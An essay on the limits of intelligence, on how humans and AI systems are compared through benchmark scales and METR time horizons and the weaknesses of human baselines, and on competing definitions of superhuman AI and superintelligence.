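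Other physical limits are even more remote. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a given space and amount of energy can hold, is about 10^42 bits for something with the size and mass of a brain. If a region can hold only a finite amount of information, it can hold only a finite number of different machines, and one of them must have the highest score on any test we choose. In this sense intelligence almost certainly has a physical top, but we can't work out from these bounds how well the best machine would do.

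The speed of light could matter sooner. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 11 minutes to a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person. If such a mind were spread across several continents, it might work more like a committee that exchanges letters than like one person.

### Time, matter and missing information

Experiments run in real time, so a medical trial that follows patients for five years would feel like 50,000 years to the mind in the last example. Simulation can replace some experiments, but Genewein and colleagues think it isn't precise enough to replace others, such as those involving living organisms, economies or the weather.

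Building things also takes time, energy and materials. Some logically possible arrangements of matter can't exist in a limited space or with limited energy. Even with a perfect design for a factory, a superintelligence would still have to wait for the concrete to set.

Measurements are never exact or complete, so no mind can predict or control everything. Given the same data, a superintelligence would face the same irreducible error as a human forecaster, though it could often collect better data.

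These limits affect what a mind can achieve in the world more than how well it can think. They apply to people and machines alike, and a mind that thinks faster will often choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The limits may greatly slow a superintelligence, but they aren't a reason to expect its ability to stop near ours.

### Logic and complexity

Logic sets limits that no amount of time or energy can remove. Turing's proof about programs that never stop applies to every computer, including brains if they are computers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A mathematician can add one of those statements as a new axiom, but the larger set will still leave other true statements unprovable. These limits apply to people too, so they aren't a reason to think that machines won't surpass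 us.

Complexity theory studies how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a planner faces n yes-or-no decisions and a list of rules that forbid certain combinations. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so each additional decision doubles the work. With a million times more computing, the planner can add only

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

decisions. A computer that could handle 60 of them in a day would now handle 80. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, six years of progress would be worth 20 decisions.

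Better methods exist for some problems of this kind, such as 3-SAT, in which each rule involves at most three decisions. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that multiplies the work by only 1.618 for each new decision. With that method, a million times more computing can handle about 29 more decisions.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that any method for 3-SAT must multiply the work by at least some fixed factor above 1 for each extra decision. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published AI-generated proofs that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the time OpenAI's algorithm needs is roughly 2 to the power of

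n × log log n / √(log n),

apart from a constant factor in the exponent. For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

The discovery makes no difference yet to anyone with a real planning problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. His calculation applies to OpenAI's original version, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a simpler refutation a month later. It is still unknown whether 3-SAT has a method whose work grows only as a power of n, which is the P versus NP question.

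AI has also proved that some shortcuts don't exist. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The proof rules out a class of very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson says most experts already didn't believe in those speedups, but that the proof settles the question.

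### Whether hard problems keep minds near the human level

Some writers have argued from complexity that machines can't get far ahead of us. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs their argument this way. Most important problems are so hard that anyone can solve only small cases, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gain only slightly more from them, and change the world only a little.

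The technology writer Ramez Naam imagined a team that builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, this AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a successor as intelligent as the original.

Naam's figure also seems to conflict with his own assumptions. It looks like √2 divided by 2, which ignores that the team, with half the AI's ability, had already built a mind at level 2. If the team has ability 1 and the difficulty grows with the square, then

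next level = 2 × √(designer's level × computing power),

where computing power is 1 at the start. Successive AIs reach levels 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approach 4. Naam is right that progress levels off in this model, but it does so at four times the intelligence of the team. Doubling the computing power doubles the ceiling to 8. (The model treats intelligence as a ratio scale, so the numbers only illustrate how the assumptions work.) A steeper law of difficulty would bring the ceiling closer to the team's level, and nobody knows which law is right.

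Gwern's best objection is that complexity results usually concern the worst case, exact answers, and methods that work on every input, and people rarely need all three. For example, checking every route to find the shortest one is infeasible even for 30 cities, but researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 places. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one.

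Complexity theory also doesn't account for how fast a particular machine works. Two agents can face the same steep growth in difficulty even if one is a million times faster or has a good rule of thumb the other lacks. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where more computing alone was never enough and the large gains came from better search methods. Chess and Go are hard in the sense that worried Naam, yet machines play both far better than any human.

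Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", because some of those problems will always be difficult for computers. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against his conclusion. Proving arbitrary theorems is extremely hard, but mathematicians need proofs of particular statements, and AI has now found several that people had sought for decades or longer.

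Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. A chess player who wins 94% of games will win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Each extra neuron may have added less than the one before, but humans still ended up in control of the planet. This reply is weaker than the one about worst cases, because small advantages don't always add up. A delivery company with slightly better routes may take its rivals' customers, but a doctor who is slightly better at diagnosing a rare disease may help only one more patient a year.

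*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI. Cryptography is a good counterexample, because cipher designers try to make almost every case hard, not just the worst one. A machine that tried every 256-bit key and erased one bit for each would need about 3 × 10^56 joules at the Landauer limit, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will give out in its lifetime. To read an encrypted message, a superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

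The hardness argument therefore gives good reasons to believe that intelligence has limits, but little reason to expect them near human level. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that even human learning is far from its limit, because people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study and could learn from much better material.

Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. But they say we can't tell from the limits on their list whether a superintelligence could do particular things like cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Nobody yet knows how much computing, data and experiment each of those tasks would require.

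## Where people fall when they and AI systems take the same tests

Nobody can calculate where humans stand on Legg and Hutter's score, but people and AI systems can take the same tests. Researchers have built two kinds of scale from the results. In one, they add human scores to the statistical models that rank AI systems. In the other, they measure each task by how long it takes a person.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

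A benchmark can only distinguish between AI systems if it is neither far too easy nor far too hard for them. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In their Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues work around this limit by linking benchmarks through AI models that were tested on more than one.

Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy benchmark and model B gets 88%. On a hard benchmark, B gets 27% and model C gets 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is 2 units above A, and C is 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, although the two never took the same test.

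Slopes matter because the same rise in score can represent very different amounts of progress. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks), two benchmarks with the same difficulty in its Capabilities Index. A model has to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, but GPT-5's score of 2.65 is little help in comparing the model with a chemist.

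### Groups of people as test-takers

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale, using scores from published studies and treating each group as if it were another AI model. Its "average humans" are mostly online crowd workers, and its "skilled generalists" are educated people working outside their own specialty. A committee's score combines the work of several people.

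| Group | Capability | Benchmarks with a human score | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | Not yet in March 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The steps from average human to skilled generalist and from skilled generalist to domain expert are each about one unit, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The step from domain expert to top performer is about two units. If the scale is right, AI went from average to expert in about three years, while chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion. But the groups being compared also differ, since the average human on this scale is well above a beginner.

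The lab's forecast has a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028. The strongest model in its data, GPT-5, was released in August 2025 and scored 2.81. At 0.55 units a year, scores would reach 4.53 just over three years later, in autumn 2028. The lab's date requires about 0.8 units a year. The interval is therefore narrow compared with the effect of choosing a different trend, and it doesn't reflect the chance that 4.53 is the wrong target.

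A reader of the lab's post objected that average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts all still have jobs, so in some sense AI can't have passed them. The lab replied that its result covers only closed technical questions, on which experts with limited time scored worse than the best models. That is a fair answer, but "passed domain experts" is a misleading description of such a narrow result.

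### Why average people outranked the experts

These results come from 30 of the 38 benchmarks. The lab removed the other eight because they are easy for people and have been hard for AI models. One of them is VPCT, in which test-takers look at a simple drawing and predict where a ball will end up. When the lab kept all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

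The cause is the way the model measures difficulty. Almost all its test-takers are AI systems, so a benchmark counts as hard if AI systems do badly on it. Suppose a puzzle benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a science benchmark has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. If average people get 90% of the puzzles right, then

capability = 3 + ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 5.2.

If scientists from other fields get 22% on the science questions, then

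capability = 2 + ln(0.22/0.78) ≈ 0.7.

The scientists would probably have done very well on the puzzles, but they never took them. A model that places everyone on one scale has no puzzle scores for the scientists, so it rates the crowd workers as far more capable.

The lab also tried keeping every benchmark and filling in some of the missing scores with its own estimates. This put most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than the lab thought reasonable. The lab suspects the remaining error comes from missing data, because no average people had taken the hardest tests.

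Without the eight benchmarks, the groups come out in a sensible order, but the scale mostly measures technical and scientific knowledge.

### Four abilities in place of one

In September 2026 the lab published a version that kept the easy benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and four weights, a₁ to a₄, which determine how much each ability helps. If g is the score that someone would get by guessing, then

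expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))).

The formula adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. Its expected score on a four-option exam can't fall below 25%, so it can't produce the 21.9% that the skilled generalists scored on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a graduate-level science test.

The main difficulty is a lack of data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. That is very little for estimating four abilities, and different runs of the program produced different estimates. The lab therefore added two assumptions. It required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and applied the same rule to the other groups with an obvious order. It also set the program to favor, but not require, estimates in which each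 new model in a family is better than the last.

With both assumptions, all the runs found the same four abilities, and the model predicted scores it hadn't been fitted to far better than the single scale did. But the lab has now set the order of the human groups itself, so the data can only affect the size of the gaps between them.

The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

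- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning.** The best models are above every human group. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, people with relevant PhDs scored 43% and the best model 81%. The lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at research, since even models from 2023 are ahead of the people on this ability.
- **Fluid intelligence.** This depends mostly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. The best models are probably above average humans and level with skilled generalists. If the trend continues, they will reach domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028.
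- **Agentic capabilities.** These are for long tasks that take many steps, such as programming. The best models reached skilled generalists at about the end of August 2026, and the lab expects them to pass committees of experts by mid-2027.
- **Legacy question answering.** People are ahead, but only of old models. Nobody has run the tests that define this ability on the latest ones.

The forecasts assume that AI keeps improving at the pace of the previous year and a half. They also depend on where the program places the human groups, which varied between runs. In four of the ten runs, the groups were on average 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.71 units higher on fluid intelligence. With those placements, AI would soon be ahead of every human group at agentic work but still below the average person on fluid intelligence. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so the data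 don't show which is right.

This is less surprising given the gaps in the human scores. The lab has no human scores for the three benchmarks that define agentic capabilities, so it has to infer people's positions from other tests. It also has no expert scores for the three that define fluid intelligence. The conclusion that experts still lead AI on abstract puzzles therefore depends heavily on the plausible but untested assumption that experts are at least as good at them as science graduates, who scored 98% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

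### Where people still lead

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of a benchmark made up of abstract puzzles. The average human test-taker gets 60%, but a panel of people together solved practically every puzzle. The model's score is therefore above the human average but not superhuman.

The best evidence that people outperform AI systems on long tasks comes from work that is hard to grade automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its Capabilities Index.

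METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests for AI and had its researchers judge the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

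### Human working time as a unit

METR is better known for measuring tasks by how long they take people. Its "time horizon" for an AI system is the length of task that the system completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the system is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task, with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in four hours and nine hours, the task counts as six hours long, since √(4 × 9) = 6. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve of the form

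chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, a system with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance on tasks of about 7 hours and a 9% chance on tasks of 270 hours.

The 50% is an average over tasks that can differ a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

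In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the new rate, the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

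Time is a ratio scale, but a task that takes people twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard for an AI. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time people need. Difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon could grow very fast for a while just because the best models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

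Ho and colleagues connected this scale to their own. Among AI models, their capability number C predicts the time horizon well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, close to METR's figure. The same formula gives the lab's domain expert a time horizon of two hours, its average human five seconds, and its top performer about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. The first two figures are far too low, since many experts finish projects that take months and an average person can cook a meal. The formula works for AI models because models that know more have also tended to be better at long tasks. But people who know much less than an AI can still work towards a goal for weeks, so a person and an AI with the same capability score can differ greatly in how long a task they can complete.

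### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR likens the people who attempt them to new hires, who would usually be slower than someone who already knows the project. METR expects time horizons to vary by several factors of ten across all economically valuable work.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that this is right. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on those tasks is therefore around two to four hours, far below 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long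 as Google's.

These ratios are less damaging than the title suggests. Naam estimated METR's horizons by extrapolating from the Epoch index, and a gap of 33 or 41 times is within the range METR expects between different kinds of work. OpenAI's success rate on these tasks also doubled in seven months, from only 23% in March. But Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't guarantee that an AI can do three days of an employee's work.

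The human times are uncertain as well. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages the times of successful attempts only. If three people give up on a task and two finish it, only the two who finish affect its estimated length. Counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon.

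ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finished them sooner than others would have. Hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the growth in horizons would look slower than it is.

### When people can no longer supply the unit

A scale based on human time gets harder to use as AI improves, because people must first be timed on the longest tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) lists only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and treats the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

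METR has since added harder tasks, but on the current trend AI systems will soon surpass those too. If the horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, it will reach 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in November 2027 and 2,700 hours (about 16 months of work) a year later. Having three people each attempt a single 2,700-hour task would take four years of paid work in total. Even if they worked at the same time, the result would take 16 months, and several new generations of AI would have come out by then.

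The other problem is one that more money wouldn't solve. The time horizon is the point where the curve falls to 50%, so it is finite only if the AI does worse on longer tasks. Suppose one system succeeds at 70% of tasks whatever their length and another succeeds at 90%. Neither curve ever reaches 50%, so both horizons are infinite, and the scale can't show that the second system is better. Some tasks also have no human completion time. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, for example, so there is no successful attempt to time.

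An online essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, predicts that the time horizon in its original form will eventually not be worth keeping. Most tasks that take people more than 16 hours aren't self-contained, so a test made of self-contained tasks becomes a poor guide to real work. One replacement the essay discusses is training AI judges to estimate task difficulty. Many of the new measures wouldn't use human hours, and they could extend above the human range but would lack a natural point of comparison with people.

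### Who the human test-takers were

All these comparisons depend on human baselines, which are the scores or times of a stated group of people. METR's baselines are better documented than most. Its test-takers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The horizon therefore compares AI with well-qualified specialists who are new to a project. A typical office worker would need much longer for the same tasks, or couldn't do them at all.

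The baselines on the lab's scale are far more uneven. The top-performer baseline of 4.53 comes from two people, an expert player of a game about guessing where photographs were taken and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on a set of competition problems called MATH. In the September version, the lab moved the medallist down to "domain expert", although nothing about the person had changed. The forecast for when AI will reach "top performers" therefore depends partly on how the lab labels two people.

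The 40% score given for skilled generalists on the same problems comes from one computer science student who wasn't especially fond of mathematics. Both people answered questions from every level of difficulty, but the lab compares them with AI models that answered only the hardest level. Both would probably have scored lower on the hardest questions alone.

Some "human scores" are not what any person or team scored on the test. One of the domain experts' figures, 89.8% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, is the exam designers' estimate, based on how top students do in other exams. One of the two scores for committees of experts, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with one another. The other, 35% on FrontierMath, combines the results of several teams, none of which solved that many problems alone. The teams had about 40 members in all, many of them undergraduates,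 who worked for up to four and a half hours and could use the internet.

Selecting questions can distort a baseline even when the people tested are well qualified and motivated. GPQA's Diamond set consists of questions chosen because experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts had got them wrong. The human scores were calculated from the same answers, so the experts' 81% is probably too high and the non-experts' 22% too low. When OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs, they scored 70%. An AI that scores 75% is therefore above the new expert baseline but below the original one.

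In a 2025 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that these are generally not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims about humans and AI. Researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit without deciding which population those people should represent. On MMLU, for example, crowd workers got 34.5%, while random guessing would get 25%. That score may reflect how well adults in general would do, or how well people do when they answer questions online for small payments and have little reason to spend ten minutes on one.

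In 2023, Simone Tedeschi and colleagues examined claims that AI systems had "superhuman" language understanding. They found that, on several tests in the SuperGLUE collection, AI systems had answered every question, while people had answered only a small sample. If people get 90 out of 100 sampled questions right, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. A system that scores 93% on the full test might therefore be better than people or slightly worse.

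Researchers could fix much of this at moderate cost. They could give the same people both easy and hard tests, pay them for right answers, allow them the same time and tools as the AI, and publish every score along with the average. The lab currently knows less about the abilities of the people in its comparisons than about those of AI models released last month. It says better human data, especially on long tasks, would be the best way to narrow its forecasts.

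## How superhuman ability and superintelligence are defined

Whether an AI is better than experts at a test can depend on which experts took it. Anyone who defines superhuman ability or superintelligence must say which humans the AI has to beat, what tools those people may use, which tasks count, and how large the AI's lead must be.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim leaves most of these choices open. It holds under a definition based on task performance, but fails under one that requires the full range of human mental abilities and under another that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers.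 Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts may be out of date, but newer evidence wouldn't make the definitions agree in general because they measure different things.

### Which humans

The first well-known definition comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must therefore beat the best lawyer at law and the best composer at music.

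Good used his definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that those machines could design even better ones. The machine only has to surpass people at designing machines for this argument to work. An AI that was far better than people at AI research but mediocre at everything else might start the same process without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

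In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also took the best humans as the standard, defining a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds theirs in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they aren't intellects and are worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

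In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the example of looking up a fact online. One person searching at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once are only a little faster than one. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually build the others, so the differences might not last.

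Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use percentiles in *Levels of AGI*:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

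Skilled adults are people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means literate adults who are fluent in English. Morris and colleagues judge breadth separately from performance level, so the chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while a superintelligence is a general system at the top level. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that reaches the "competent" level on most cognitive tasks.

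On a bell curve, the last step in the table, from virtuoso to superhuman, is at least as large as the step from the median to virtuoso. The virtuoso threshold, the 99th percentile, is 2.3 standard deviations above the median. Among a million skilled adults, 10,000 are at or above that threshold, and the best is about 4.8 standard deviations above the median.

Romero and colleagues want each level of an ability to represent the share of all people who can answer questions of that difficulty, rather than a single reference point such as "average person" or "expert". This works well within the human range, but above it the share is always zero, so the scale can't distinguish a slightly superhuman system from a vastly superhuman one.

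The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. An AI could be better than every individual physicist and still discover less in a year than all of them combined. The ban would cover that AI only if "all humans" means each person separately.

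### With what tools

People get better as their tools and teachers improve, so the top of the human range rises. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made significantly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. The players had learned from the programs beforehand but did not use them during games.

Taking tools away has the opposite effect. In 2025 Microsoft announced a system that correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI. The system therefore beat unaided doctors on these cases, though few doctors would tackle such cases without help.

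Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. With 30,000 experts, the system would have at most a year to outperform 300,000 person-years of work. Genewein and colleagues fix these conditions because people who could use any tool could match a superintelligence at every task by building one and asking it for the answer.

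They compare the AI with a group because one AI may run as millions of copies, which makes it hard to say what counts as an individual. The group's result is the best it could achieve by any arrangement, including leaving the whole job to its most brilliant member. The arrangement matters because extra people don't always help. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that important discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. If bad organisation caused the fall, 30,000 experts are not much harder to beat than a good small team. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought the easy discoveries had been made first, since each of his own experiments had to be much more complicated than the last. In that case, the large group is much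 harder to beat, but nobody can settle which explanation is right by running the ten-year contest.

Genewein and colleagues considered another test, which a system passes if it does equally well with or without help from a large group of people. Chess engines nearly pass this test, since a human partner can hardly improve their play. The researchers decided against the test because it may be much harder to pass if people can keep improving themselves with AI. They also thought it would encourage the mistake of calling people obsolete, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

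### Which tasks

Good's phrase "all the intellectual activities" allows no exceptions. Most later definitions allow a few, with phrases such as "practically every field" or "virtually all tasks". All of these definitions exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman in only one field each. The Legg–Hutter score is at the other extreme, covering every environment a computer could run. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence also counts tasks a system could learn but can't yet do.

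The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, makes the list of tasks more concrete by requiring that a system be able to replace humans in 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

Counting jobs can be stricter than counting tasks. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, and an AI is far better than any person at 19 of them but can't do the last. It can do 95% of the tasks, but it can't take over the job. However, counting only remote jobs is less strict in one way, because it leaves out the thinking that nurses and plumbers do at work.

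### How large a lead

Some definitions of superintelligence don't require a system to outperform the best people. The commentator Thompson, in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, defines it as the level of an expert human in practically any field. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower standard of performance, requiring a system only to match people across most domains or tasks. The system must also be able to pursue broad goals on its own for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Most researchers would call a system that matches people across most domains or tasks AGI.

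Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives perhaps the most demanding definition of superintelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense wouldn't qualify.

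Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes we can compare intelligence between systems, and for simplicity he supposes that some measure gives every system a value. Ranking them wouldn't be enough, because AI++ requires comparing the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human with the gap between that human and the AI. Suppose the mouse scores 10 and the human scores 200. If we compare the gaps by subtraction, the human is 190 points above the mouse, so AI++ starts at 390. If we compare them by division, the human scores 20 times as high as the mouse, so AI++ starts at 4,000.

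The AI Futures Project also defines superintelligence by comparing gaps, but with a smaller one. It is the last of five milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI that can do as much coding as the entire human coding staff of a leading AI company working without AI.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an automated coder that also chooses and interprets experiments as well as the company's research staff would if every member were as good as the best one.
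- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** one whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.
- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI:** a system that could take over the 95% of remote jobs.
- **Superintelligence:** a system that could do those jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

"Superhuman" has an unusual meaning in this list, since the superhuman researcher only has to match the best human.

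The rule for superintelligence is

threshold = best human + 2 × (best human − median professional).

On the scale to which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups, top performers are at 4.53 and domain experts at 2.54. If we treat the domain experts as median professionals, the threshold is

4.53 + 2 × (4.53 − 2.54) = 8.51.

If we use the skilled generalists, at 1.54, the result is 10.51. The project defines its "median professional" as the median of everyone who took the SAT (the American college admission test), if they had all trained for the job. Without this adjustment, the bar would depend on how many people a profession attracts and how able they are. This person probably falls between the skilled generalist and the domain expert on the lab's scale.

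Oddly, the rule makes superintelligence easier to reach when the median professional is better, because raising the median by one unit lowers the threshold by two. Raising the best human's level by one unit raises the threshold by three. The estimate of that level, 4.53, comes from only two people, and an error of half a unit in it would move the threshold by 1.5.

### Why the rule needs an interval scale

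These sums only make sense if a unit is the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. But someone could replace every capability number C on the scale that Ho and colleagues built with e^C, which in the simplest item response model is the odds of correctly answering a question of zero difficulty. Every mind would keep its place in the ranking. The best human would be at 92.8 and the domain expert at 12.7, so the threshold would be

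92.8 + 2 × (92.8 − 12.7) = 253.

Converted back to the original scale, that threshold is 5.53 instead of 8.51. A system at 7 would therefore be a superintelligence on one scale but not on the other, even though both scales rank every mind in the same order.

The AI Futures Project measures gaps in ability in standard deviations derived from rank, rather than in benchmark units. It imagines an endless supply of people generated by the same process as the real population, as if from parallel Earths. It then finds the AI's percentile among them and uses a bell curve to convert that percentile to standard deviations. If the best human is one in ten million, that person is 5.2 standard deviations above the median, and a superintelligence must be at 15.6. About one person in 10^54 would reach that level. This gives a definite number, but nobody can observe how well such a person would perform at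 any task.

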